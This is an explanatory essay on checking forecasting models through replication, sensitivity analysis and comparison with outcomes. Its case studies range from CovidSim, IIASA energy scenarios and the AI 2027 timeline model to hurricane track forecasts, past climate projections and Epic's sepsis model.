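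At first the two models disagreed badly. In some of the original's runs, the policies being tested seemed to have prevented the epidemic. Watts (2021), in *A Covid Model's Agent-Based Reproduction*, traces this to a bug in the code that created the first infections for those policies. The program should have used the same starting infections with and without a policy, but it didn't, and in some runs too few people were infected at the start for the disease to take off. This could make a policy look more effective than it was, and the failed runs weren't visible in the published averages.

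After the researchers who rebuilt the model corrected the bug, the two models agreed fairly well, although the original model's results still fell outside the new model's 95% range more often than they should have. The bug may have been introduced after Eglen's check, but a rerun would have reproduced it even if it was already in the code.

While rebuilding the model, the team also found that its published description was incomplete. They had hoped to work from the paper alone but had to consult the code, where they found an undocumented conversion between age groups and a death rate with a misleading name. They did not test the data. They took contact rates and hospital admission rates from the original, and used its figures to derive a single death rate of 12.4% for all hospital patients, in intensive care or not. They thought this rate was unlikely to be true but used it because they were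 trying to match the model, not improve it, so any error in it would be in both models.

### Moving a climate model to another computer

Running the same code on a different machine can also reveal a bug, if the results differ by more than rounding can explain. The results are rarely identical, because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of a sum can change the answer. On a machine that keeps three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different machines, and different versions of the software that translates code into machine instructions, may add numbers in different orders. In a simulated atmosphere, tiny differences double every two or three days, so two computers soon produce different weather. They should still produce the same climate, meaning the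 same averages and variability over many years.

In *Replicability of the EC-Earth3 Earth system model* (2020), Massonnet, Ménégoz and colleagues tested whether a European climate model gives the same results on supercomputers in Reading and Barcelona. They ran the model five times on each machine, for 20 simulated years each time, with tiny changes to the starting sea temperatures to show the model's natural variation. They then compared 13 variables, such as rainfall, wind and sea ice, using a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate.

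Version 3.1 of the model gave significantly different results on the two machines for four of the 13 variables. If the tests were independent, the chance of four or more false alarms would be about 0.3%, but the variables tend to move together. The largest differences were around Antarctica, where the gap in average September sea ice was more than twice the range between runs on either machine. Massonnet and colleagues suspect that the programmers had failed to declare an array, or list of numbers, in the code for river runoff, so each machine filled it with its own default values. Massonnet's team could also run version 3.1 only by switching off a safety option that stops the program when it divides by zero or makes a similar error. Version 3.2 showed no significant difference in any variable.

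That pass is weaker evidence than it may seem. With five runs on each machine, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in a variable only if the averages are at least two standard deviations apart. A standard deviation here measures the usual spread between runs. *Replicability in Earth System Models*, by Keller, Alerany Solé and Acosta, combines several measures and statistical tests into a more sensitive check. They estimate that it can detect a difference of one standard deviation with five runs, about 0.35 with 20 and about 0.3 with 50.

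To decide how large a difference must be to count, Massonnet and colleagues took 100 runs of an American model, all made on one computer, and split them into two groups of 50. They compared the groups over a period when both had the same inputs. The typical difference was between 0.11 and 0.16 standard deviations, depending on the variable, so they proposed treating anything above 0.2 as a real change in climate. By that standard, even 50 runs on each machine would be too few to detect the smallest changes that matter. They advise climate scientists to assume that moving a model to a new computer changes its results until someone shows otherwise.

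## Changing the inputs and assumptions

A model can give the same result on every computer even if that result depends on one doubtful number. Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much the output changes. A reviewer can do this without waiting for events, so it suits models of distant or rare events, for which backtests provide very little evidence.

The reviewer first picks an output that matters to the decision, such as total deaths or the price of insurance cover. They then list the inputs that might affect it and give each a range, based on data where possible and on judgment otherwise. The list can also include an assumption about the model's structure, as a switch between two versions. The reviewer runs the model many times, drawing a new value for every input on each run, and calculates how much of the variation in the output comes from each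 input. The team that traced half the variation in CovidSim's predicted deaths to three inputs used this method.

A common measure of an input's importance is the first-order index. It is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed that one input. For an output *Y* and an input *X<sub>i</sub>*, it is

$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathrm{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X_i)\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

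Var(*Y*) is the variance of *Y* when every input varies. The term in brackets is the variance that remains when *X<sub>i</sub>* is fixed, and E averages this over the possible values of *X<sub>i</sub>*.

Suppose a model builds breeder reactors, which produce more nuclear fuel than they use, only if uranium is scarce and coal is expensive. The two conditions are independent, and each has an even chance of being true. The output is 1 if the model builds breeders and 0 if it doesn't. It builds them a quarter of the time, so the variance is 1/4 × 3/4, or 3/16. If uranium is known to be plentiful, the output is always 0 and so is the variance. If uranium is known to be scarce, the output depends only on coal and the variance is 1/4. The average of the two variances is 1/8, so fixing uranium removes 1/16, a third of the original variance. Uranium therefore has an index of one third, and so does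 coal. The remaining third comes from the interaction between them and can't be assigned to either input alone.

Many modellers save time by changing one input at a time and leaving the others at their usual values. Suppose a model usually assumes plentiful uranium and cheap coal, and its result reverses only when uranium is scarce and coal is expensive. A reviewer who changed each input separately would see no effect and wrongly conclude that neither matters.

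The problem grows quickly with the number of inputs. Rescale ten inputs so that each runs from −1 to 1, and the possible combinations fill a ten-dimensional cube. Someone who starts at the centre and changes one input at a time never moves further than 1 from the centre, so every run lies inside the sphere that just touches the cube's faces. With two inputs, the equivalent circle fills 79% of the square. With ten, the sphere's share of the cube is

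$$\frac{\pi^5/5!}{2^{10}} = \frac{2.55}{1024} \approx 0.25\%$$

Even that overstates how much the method covers, because the runs lie only on ten lines through the sphere. The rest of the cube contains the cases where several inputs are far from their usual values at once. A reviewer can work out those cases from the single changes if the inputs' effects simply add up, but has to run them if the inputs interact, as uranium and coal do above.

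### The IIASA energy scenarios

In 1973 the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, began a seven-year study of the world's energy system. It took over 225 person-years and had a research budget of about 6.5 million dollars. The final report, *Energy in a Finite World* (1981), set out two scenarios for energy supply up to 2030, one with high economic growth and one with low. Wolf Häfele, who led the study, drew several "robust" conclusions from them, including that nuclear power would supply about 23% of the world's energy in 2030 in either scenario.

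The team divided the world into seven regions and used three linked computer models. One estimated how much energy each region would need. The second, MESSAGE, calculated the cheapest way to supply that energy, within limits the team set on how fast each region could extract fuels and build power stations. The third estimated the effects on the economy.

Bill Keepin came to IIASA in 1981 to study the models. In *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios* (1983), he reports reproducing much of their output with a hand calculator. He did this, for example, for the oil supply of a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. The inputs gave this region 17,480 gigawatt-years of cheap oil and 3,300 of a more expensive kind. (A gigawatt-year is the energy a one-gigawatt supply delivers in a year.) The inputs also capped production in each five-year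 period. Keepin assumed that the region would pump as much as the cap allowed and use the cheapest oil first.

Under this rule, 16,875 gigawatt-years of cheap oil had been used by the end of the period labelled 2015, leaving 605. The ceiling for the next period was 260 a year, or 1,300 over five years, so the cheap oil would run out before the period ended. It would supply about 120 a year on average, and the more expensive oil would supply the other 140. For imports, Keepin copied the import ceiling. When Keepin plotted the model's results on the same graph, they fell almost exactly on the lines from this calculation. The calculation for coal was even simpler, because the output was the production ceiling.

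For electricity, Keepin ranked the technologies by cost and let each grow as fast as its limit allowed until the total met demand. In the same region's high scenario, the result was identical to the model's until 2010. After that the two differed somewhat, because the model penalised leaving coal plants idle.

These short calculations showed clearly which inputs mattered. Electricity cost 136 dollars per kilowatt-year from a conventional reactor and 143 from a breeder. The inputs had this region running out of cheap uranium in 2005. The more expensive uranium raised the cost of conventional nuclear power to 146 dollars, which made breeders 3 dollars, or about 2%, cheaper. Because MESSAGE minimises total cost, it then added breeders at the maximum rate allowed. The amount of cheap uranium was uncertain. In the low scenario for Latin America, the inputs classed 1.6% of the uranium as cheap,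 and Keepin calculated that raising this share to 8.7% would eliminate breeders.

One regional scenario didn't match its documentation. For South and Southeast Asia and most of sub-Saharan Africa, Keepin found a plan without breeder reactors that cost 119.2 billion dollars at the documented prices, against 120.4 billion for IIASA's supposedly cheapest plan. The discrepancy arose because the computer's input file included a cheaper type of coal plant for the first 25 years. Keepin could find no mention of the plant's lower costs in the documentation. With this plant included, IIASA's plan was the cheaper of the two.

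IIASA's researchers had also run some sensitivity tests. In one, they doubled the cost of every method of generating electricity, and demand fell by only 8%. But doubling every cost doesn't change how the methods rank by cost, and that ranking determined which power stations the model built. A 1975 IIASA report on an early version of the model had found that one technology's share of energy supply could range from nothing to over 70% as costs varied. Keepin complained that the later documentation did not cite this result.

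Keepin's own test used the low scenario for the United States and Canada. Raising nuclear costs by 16% and the limit on coal extraction by 7% cut nuclear power's share of electricity in 2030 from 77% to zero and increased coal's from 8% to 85%. Keepin concluded that the projections were opinion, not credible scientific analysis, and repeated this in a journal article, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (1984).

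### The modellers' rebuttal

Häfele and Rogner (1984) replied in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios?* that Keepin had misunderstood the purpose of the models, which was to keep the many figures in each scenario consistent with one another, not to forecast. They added that the modellers already knew that this kind of program switches completely to whichever option is slightly cheaper, and that its solutions look obvious once found.

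They argued that most of the work had gone into the inputs that Keepin took as given. To set the coal ceiling for the region containing Western Europe, Australia and South Africa, the team had to treat each area separately. Otherwise the model would have treated Australian coal as available in Europe without shipping. Import limits had to allow for port capacity and other regions' willingness to export.

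Schrattenholzer (1984), an insider, explains the tight limits in *Experience with the Operation of an Energy Model Set*. When the study began, people seriously doubted that the world could meet its future energy demand. The team raised its limits on supply and lowered its projections of demand until the two just overlapped, which left "very little room for optimization". Häfele and Rogner counted this narrow range of workable options as one of the study's findings.

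Häfele and Rogner also put Keepin's changes for North America into the MESSAGE model, which took about five minutes. Nuclear power shrank but did not disappear. When they looked for the reason, they found that Keepin's 7% was the increase in the total coal the region could extract over fifty years. All the extra coal came in the last two five-year periods, and the annual ceiling for 2030 had to rise by nearly 40%. Keepin's appendix gives the annual figures, but the main text mentions only the 7%. Häfele and Rogner then reran the model with the larger increase.

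| North America, low scenario | Nuclear electricity in 2030 (gigawatt-years) | Of which from breeders |
|---|---|---|
| IIASA's original | 491 | 301 |
| Nuclear costs up 16%, coal ceiling up 7% | 160 | 37 |
| Nuclear costs up 16%, late coal ceiling up about 40% | 17 | 0 |
| Keepin's hand calculation | 0 | 0 |

Häfele and Rogner were right that a 40% increase is not a minor change, so Keepin's claim that small changes would eliminate nuclear power in this scenario is wrong. But their first rerun supports the broader criticism, because modest changes cut nuclear output by two-thirds and breeder output by nearly nine-tenths. Much larger changes in cost were already happening. Keepin cites International Atomic Energy Agency figures showing that by 1982 the real costs of both coal and nuclear electricity were more than double what the study had assumed. In most countries, the cost of nuclear plants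 was also rising faster than that of coal plants.

Keepin's finding that the models mostly returned their inputs also stands, because Häfele and Rogner defended this in their rebuttal instead of denying it. Checking that a scenario adds up is useful. For example, Keepin had suggested in an earlier discussion that coal could replace nuclear power in the region containing Western Europe, and Häfele and Rogner pointed out that coal there was already at its limit. But if the models only keep the figures consistent, they add no evidence that the figures are right. The two scenarios' agreement on 23% nuclear power is also weak evidence, because both used the same costs for every technology.

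Häfele and Rogner separately argued that conventional reactors alone would run short of uranium some time after 2020 or 2030. That may have been a good reason to expect breeders eventually, but it depended on estimates of uranium supply and nuclear demand, not on the 2% cost advantage in the model.

Keepin went too far in calling the inputs arbitrary. The critique deliberately did not assess whether most of the basic assumptions were realistic, so it could show only that the published justification for them was thin. According to the rebuttal, earlier stages of the study produced these assumptions, but it gives few details of how.

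The two sides also disagreed about how the study's publications had described its methods. Wynne (1983), in *Models, Muddles and Megapolicies*, a companion to Keepin's paper, reports that people at IIASA first responded that everyone in the field already knew the models did very little. Wynne found that the study's publications and the views of outside experts contradicted this. The publications described a loop in which the three models repeatedly corrected one another. In practice, the link from the economic model back to the demand model existed only "in theory", and researchers made many of the adjustments by hand. Wynne distinguishes iteration, in which a stated rule uses one result to correct the next, from rerunning a model with new inputs until the user is satisfied. Häfele and Rogner answered that the report contained no claim that the loop was formally closed, and that human judgment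 was a virtue. The report does include an admission that the loop was not formally closed, but a reader of the shorter summaries could easily have missed it.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

The IIASA model's results changed too much when costs changed slightly. A forecasting model of AI progress had the opposite fault, since its results hardly changed with an input that should have mattered a great deal. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027, a story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027, along with a set of models. One predicted when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply.

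In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs under a pseudonym went through the model's code and published a long critique (titotal, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*). The critique first examines a method that extrapolates AI's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. They gave roughly equal weight to a curve on which every doubling takes the same time and one, which they called superexponential, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

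The published description did not include an equation for the second curve, so titotal derived one. If the first doubling takes *T*<sub>0</sub> and each later one is shorter by a fraction *α*, the time needed for *n* doublings is a geometric series, *T*<sub>0</sub>(1 − (1 − *α*)<sup>*n*</sup>)/*α*. Solving for *n* gives the horizon after a time *t*, starting from *H*<sub>0</sub>:

$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{\alpha t}{T_0}\right)^{\ln 2/\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

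The exponent is negative, so the horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at *t* = *T*<sub>0</sub>/*α*. With the forecasters' central values, this takes 45 months. That time doesn't depend on the starting horizon or on the horizon a superhuman coder would need, so with those values the curve gets from any starting horizon to any required one in less than four years.

A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most common arrival date in the simulation was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The equation shows why the change had so little effect on the accelerating curve. One forecaster thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of a month and a half of work, about ten doublings above 15 minutes. With steady doubling, the wait is 3.8 years from 15 minutes and about 17 years from 15 nanoseconds. On the accelerating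 curve, it is 2.4 years from 15 minutes and 3.7 years from 15 nanoseconds. Making the AI 60 billion times worse at the start costs it about 15 months. (These figures leave out a further adjustment in the model for AI speeding up AI research.)

As titotal accepts, a curve that eventually becomes infinite can still be a reasonable approximation over a short period, but someone then has to justify its shape. The forecast also depends heavily on *α*, which the original model fixed at 10% in every simulation. The other main forecaster set the threshold at ten years of work, or about 20,000 hours. The accelerating curve reaches that threshold in 51 months if *α* is 5%, 37 months if it is 10%, and 28 months if it is 15%. The original model also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although the measurements behind it had wide error bars.

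Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had already released a revised model on 8 June that allowed for uncertainty in *α*. Lifland also checked the critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to several changes to the model's description. One was to drop an argument for faster growth. AI companies now release models sooner after training them, and the forecasters had taken this as a sign that progress was accelerating, but titotal pointed out that shorter delays make progress look faster than it is. Lifland still disagreed about the overall approach, and the team defended its model as the least bad one available. In titotal's view, the revision fixed some of the problems but left most of them.

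By August 2026 the team had largely moved away from time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say that the method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon would be enough to automate coding, or whether any finite one would be, and people disagree strongly about how fast the trend should accelerate. The current model also uses AI companies' revenue, but it gives most weight to coding uplift, meaning how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The authors also offer a simple version in which the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. If the uplift is now *u*<sub>0</sub>, full automation corresponds to an uplift of *u*<sub>1</sub>, and each doubling takes *T* months, the wait is

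$$t = T \log_2 \frac{u_1 - 1}{u_0 - 1}$$

Daniel Kokotajlo's central estimates are an uplift of 2 now, an uplift of 20 at full automation and a doubling time of five months, which give a wait of 21 months. In this version the starting value matters. If AI now makes programmers 4 times as fast, as Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey, the wait is 13 months. If the uplift is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, the wait is 44 months. Changing only the doubling time, to 3.5 months, gives 15 months, and changing only the uplift at full automation, to 32, gives 25. Combining a current uplift of 4 with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 9 months. Better measurements of how much AI helps programmers today would therefore be the most useful.

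A simpler model makes these dependencies easier to see, but it doesn't make the inputs more reliable. METR, which tests AI systems and made the original time-horizon measurements, published such a model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The paper describes its assumptions as "basically educated guesses", some of them taken from other timeline models. If one of those shared guesses were wrong, it would affect both models, and varying the other inputs would not reveal the error.

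Sensitivity analysis tests only the assumptions that someone thinks to vary. IIASA's researchers doubled all the costs in their model, but the documented tests did not change the cost of one power source relative to another. Before titotal's critique, another reader of the AI 2027 code had found the accelerating curve suspicious and set its probability to about zero. That reader, who describes the experiment in *The practical value of flawed models*, had not noticed how strangely the curve behaved, or several other problems that titotal found.

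A model can also leave out a factor altogether. Until the August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project's model ignored the time needed to retrain AI systems after researchers find better methods. Including it lowered the model's probability of very rapid progress after coding is automated. Nobody could have discovered this by varying the old model's inputs, because none of them represented retraining time. The project accepts that it may have overlooked other such factors, which is partly why Lifland's forecasts are later than the model's. The AI 2027 model's median date for a superhuman coder was December 2028. Lifland's own median at the time was 2030, which Lifland now thinks looks closer to the truth.

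## Comparing past forecasts with what happened

Comparing a forecast with what happened shows its errors, even those caused by something nobody thought to vary or can yet explain. This check also needs less expertise and access than any other, because an outsider doesn't need the code or any understanding of how the model works. It requires dated predictions, a scoring rule fixed beforehand and a simple rival forecast. The date shows that the forecaster didn't know the outcome, the fixed rule stops either side from choosing a flattering measure, and the rival shows how hard the task was.

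In October 2025 Brian McNoldy, a climate scientist at the University of Miami, compared Google DeepMind's AI hurricane model with the US government's main weather model, the GFS. According to TechSpot's *Google AI weather model outperforming US supercomputer forecasts* (2025), he calculated that DeepMind's five-day forecasts of a storm's position were off by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the GFS. Five months later the US National Hurricane Center published official figures of 173 and 362 nautical miles.

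### Scoring hurricane forecasts

Hurricane track forecasts are unusually well suited to this check because there are many of them and their outcomes are known within days. Every six hours, the National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's position and wind speed at eight times up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures the distance between each forecast position and the storm's actual position.

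Under the rules in *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026), a forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both at the start of the forecast and at the time it refers to. If forecasters issue a special update, the original forecast still counts. The Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, because a model with no forecasts for the hardest storms would otherwise look more accurate than it was.

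The rival forecast, or baseline, is a statistical formula called CLIPER5. It uses the storm's current motion and the behaviour of past storms, but no information about the current state of the atmosphere. If the baseline's average error is *e<sub>b</sub>* and the forecast's is *e<sub>f</sub>*, then

$$\text{skill} = 100\% \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 100%, and one that does no better than the baseline has a skill of zero.

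Skill can improve even when errors grow. In 2025 the Center's three-day forecasts of Atlantic storms' wind speeds were off by an average of 15.8 knots, 45% more than in the previous five years. But the error of a similar baseline for wind speed rose by 65%, because the storms were much harder to predict. The Center's skill therefore rose from 43% to 50%.

The table gives the 2025 track errors in nautical miles, with the skill in brackets.

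| Ocean and time ahead | Number of forecasts | Baseline | Center's official forecast | DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, 1 day | 170 | 88.8 | 31.1 (65%) | 26.4 (70%) |
| Atlantic, 3 days | 103 | 293.5 | 81.4 (72%) | 66.5 (77%) |
| Atlantic, 5 days | 59 | 428.8 | 168.5 (61%) | 173.1 (60%) |
| Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 157 | 71.6 | 27.3 (62%) | 27.5 (62%) |
| Eastern Pacific, 3 days | 87 | 230.9 | 52.6 (77%) | 45.3 (80%) |
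| Eastern Pacific, 5 days | 49 | 403.7 | 111.9 (72%) | 87.3 (78%) |

In its first season, DeepMind's model matched or beat experienced human forecasters almost everywhere. But the evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of forecasts. The 59 five-day forecasts in the Atlantic covered at most about eleven storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors.

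These figures also allow a rough check of Google DeepMind's claim, in *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), that its model can give an extra day of warning. In the Atlantic in 2025, the model's three-day forecasts were about as accurate as the two-day forecasts of the leading European physics-based model (errors of 66.5 and 65.2 nautical miles), so the claim holds against that model. The gain over the Center's forecasters at that range was only about nine hours.

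The Center is only partly an outsider, because it scores its own forecasts and decides where each storm officially went. Google's engineers also worked closely with the Center's scientists to develop the model, according to Michigan Public (2025). But the Center had no obvious reason to exaggerate the success of a model that beat its own staff, and McNoldy's figures were close to the official ones.

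The Center published its 2025 scores in March 2026, so its 2026 scores will probably not appear until spring 2027. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, has compiled preliminary scores for 2026. Up to 6 September, DeepMind's track errors were as much as 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The two were about equally accurate on wind speed. DeepMind's track forecasts were still more accurate in mid-October, according to Lowry's *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (2026).

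Franklin's scores combine the Atlantic and the Pacific, and most of the evidence probably comes from the Pacific. In 2026, the Atlantic had only 10 named storms and one hurricane (NOAA, 2026, *Hurricane season wrap-up*), while the eastern Pacific had 20 named storms and 10 hurricanes (Commander, 2026, *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over*). DeepMind's advantage in five-day forecasts in 2025 was also in the Pacific.

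Average distance doesn't measure how steady a forecast stays as it is updated, which matters to people deciding whether to evacuate. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's average error was smaller than the official forecast's, but its predicted track jumped back and forth from one run to the next. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it settled on the right track sooner. The Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this steadiness, so a score based only on distance undervalues its forecasts.

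A model that predicts one quantity well may predict another badly. The European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks in 2025 better than the centre's physics-based model, but showed no skill in predicting wind speed, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026). In August 2026 the developers added a correction that cut the wind-speed error to a third when tested on the 2025 storms. They already knew how strong those storms had been, so storms that form after the correction will provide a better test.

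### Past projections of global warming

Climate projections take much longer to check, because natural ups and downs hide the warming trend over short periods. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020) searched old papers and reports for projections of global temperature that also gave the greenhouse-gas levels behind them, and found 17 published between 1970 and 2001. They compared each with five temperature records, from its year of publication to 2017 or to the end of the projection if that came sooner. They scored one more projection, from 2007, separately because ten years of data were too few for a firm conclusion.

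A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero. Ten of the 17 projections were consistent. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

The researchers then allowed for the fact that a projection can fail even if the model represents the climate well. Warming depends on the size of the forcing and on how strongly the climate responds to it. Forcing is the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases, airborne particles and other influences, measured in watts per square metre. Future emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth, which climate models don't try to predict.

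Suppose a modeller assumed that forcing would grow by 0.6 watts per square metre in a decade and projected 0.3°C of warming. Forcing actually grew by 0.4, and the world warmed by 0.2°C. The projection was 50% too high. But the model gave half a degree of warming per watt, and so did the real climate, so the whole error came from the assumed emissions. Hausfather and colleagues made this comparison for each projection, multiplying the ratio by the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

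$$\text{implied response} = 3.7 \times \frac{\Delta T}{\Delta F}$$

Here Δ*T* is the change in temperature and Δ*F* is the change in forcing from human activity. In the example, the implied response is 1.85°C for both the model and the world.

The best-known case is a 1988 projection by James Hansen and colleagues at NASA, which featured in testimony to Congress. Scenario B, which they called perhaps the most plausible of their three, overestimated later warming by about 54%, but its forcing also grew 27% faster than the real forcing. The model therefore warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 = 1.21). That error was within the uncertainty, so Scenario B passed the test that adjusts for forcing.

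After the adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, including five that had failed before. Only J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection, which had predicted the temperature almost perfectly, went from passing to failing. Its model responded too strongly to forcing, but Mitchell had left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled.

### Does the adjustment excuse bad forecasts?

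Gavin Schmidt (2019), one of the study's four authors, defended the adjustment in *How good have climate models been at truly predicting the future?* The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. replied in a comment that the study had confirmed what was long obvious, that Hansen's forecasts "ran hot". Pielke accepted that nobody should blame Hansen for failing to predict emissions. But he thought the right method was to pick the scenario closest to what had happened and score it without adjustment, a test on which Hansen's projection overshot.

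Another commenter compared Hansen to a doctor who estimates the cancer risk of smoking one or two packs a day. The doctor isn't wrong if a patient then smokes one and a half.

This comparison suits conditional scenarios. Pielke's method roughly makes the same correction, because it chooses a scenario using emissions that nobody knew in 1988. The adjustment corrects for the remaining difference. Mitchell's case shows that it can reveal when a forecast was accurate by luck, as well as improve the assessment of one that seemed to fail. But someone planning flood defences around Scenario B would have needed the total warming to be right, so the 54% error still matters for that use.

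Pielke also wrote in 2008 that the temperature record lay outside the range of Hansen's scenarios. By 2017 it lay within that range, with less warming than Scenario B had projected and more than Scenario C.

The adjustment also has technical problems. Schmidt acknowledges that it is "not totally obvious" how to make it, because some influences warm the planet more than others for the same forcing, and nobody knows precisely how much airborne particles have cooled the planet. The adjustment works badly for Scenario C, in which forcing stops growing after 2000 but delayed warming continues.

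Uncertainty about forcing can also make the test easier to pass. Syukuro Manabe's 1970 projection still counts as consistent after the adjustment, with a skill of 0.51 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. But the uncertainty range runs from −0.11 to 0.94, so assuming no change might have done just as well. More projections passed after the adjustment, but their average skill stayed at 0.69.

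A forecast of no change was a reasonable baseline in the early 1970s, when the world seemed to have been cooling for decades. By the 1990s, anyone could have extended the recent warming trend in a straight line, and outperforming that forecast would have been more impressive. The 17 projections also cover overlapping periods on the same planet, so they provide far fewer than 17 independent tests.

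Schmidt directs the NASA institute where Hansen's team built its model, and NASA's *Study Confirms Climate Models are Getting Future Warming Projections Right* notes that some of the models came from the agency. An outside reviewer would have been better, particularly for the adjustment, which involved many judgments. But the researchers reported results with and without the adjustment and published their data and code. An outsider can check the unadjusted result, ten out of 17, with little more than a temperature record and the old papers.

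The study's data stop in 2017 because the forcing estimates it used stop there. Including 2023, 2024 and 2025, the hottest years on record at the time, would raise the observed warming and probably make Scenario B look better and Scenario C worse. A comparison ending in 2026 would need more care because a very strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific that temporarily raises global temperatures, developed that year. It would make any projection that had been too hot look more accurate. The 2007 projection now has nearly twice as many years of data as it had in the study, so a new comparison could test it much better.

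### Matching temperatures that the modeller already knew

Modellers also test climate models by simulating the past, so they don't have to wait to compare the results with what happened. Hausfather and colleagues point out that such tests are not always independent of tuning. Climate models can't simulate every cloud, so they use approximate formulas with parameters that modellers adjust. If the modellers know how much the world warmed when they adjust these parameters, a match with past warming is weak evidence for the model.

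For example, suppose that greenhouse gases have so far added 2.5 watts per square metre of forcing and that the world has warmed by 0.75°C. One hypothetical model warms by 0.5°C per watt and has airborne particles offsetting 1 watt, so it gives 1.5 × 0.5, or 0.75°C. A second warms by 0.75°C per watt and has particles offsetting 1.5 watts, so it gives 1 × 0.75, also 0.75°C. Both match the past warming exactly. If greenhouse forcing later reaches 5 watts and the particles disappear, the first model gives 2.5°C of warming and the second 3.75°C. Real modellers face the same problem because the cooling effect of particles is so uncertain.

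A projection published in 1970 avoids this problem because its author couldn't have tuned it to temperatures in the 1990s. A fairly crude old model with a good record can therefore be better evidence than a sophisticated new one that reproduces the whole twentieth century. However, the old models' success supports only projections of average global temperature, not of rainfall in a particular country.

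### The Epic sepsis model

In sepsis, the body's reaction to an infection damages its organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software, released a model in 2018 that gives each hospital patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic kept the model proprietary, but any hospital that used it could compare the model's scores with what happened to patients.

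*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the predictions of a model developed by Epic with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63.

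Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model missed 1,709 of these, or 67%. It raised alerts for 6,971 patients, of whom only 843, or 12%, had sepsis. Since 7% of all patients had sepsis, an alert gave doctors fairly little information.

The most useful comparison for the forecasts of Epic's sepsis model was with doctors' own judgment. The model identified only 183 sepsis patients whom doctors had not treated promptly. Of the sepsis patients it missed, 60% received timely antibiotics anyway, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*.

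Epic disputed the study, and much of the gap between their figures came from how each identified sepsis and which alerts it counted. Epic used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and counted it as starting when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The researchers used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies, and ignored alerts that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition was not the one that matters to patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

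Later work supported the researchers' concern about timing. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes an evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87% to 53%, barely better than guessing, when the evaluators used only data from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who worked on that evaluation, suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected that doctors already suspected sepsis. A model that relies on such inputs can score well without giving doctors new information.

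Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a different statistical method and that hospitals can tune to their own patients. The 2021 study may not be the only reason for the change, because Epic told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*) that it had begun work on the new model in February 2021, four months before the study appeared.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the old and new versions of Epic's model on the same patients in four health systems, covering 227,091 hospital visits. The old version had an AUC of 0.65 to 0.84. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, this time in line with Epic's own figure of 0.83 to 0.86.

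With the alert level set to catch 60% of the sepsis cases tested, 74% to 87% of the patients flagged still did not have sepsis. The score needed to catch that share ranged from 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital can't safely copy another hospital's setting. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the alerts caught about 42% of all cases there.

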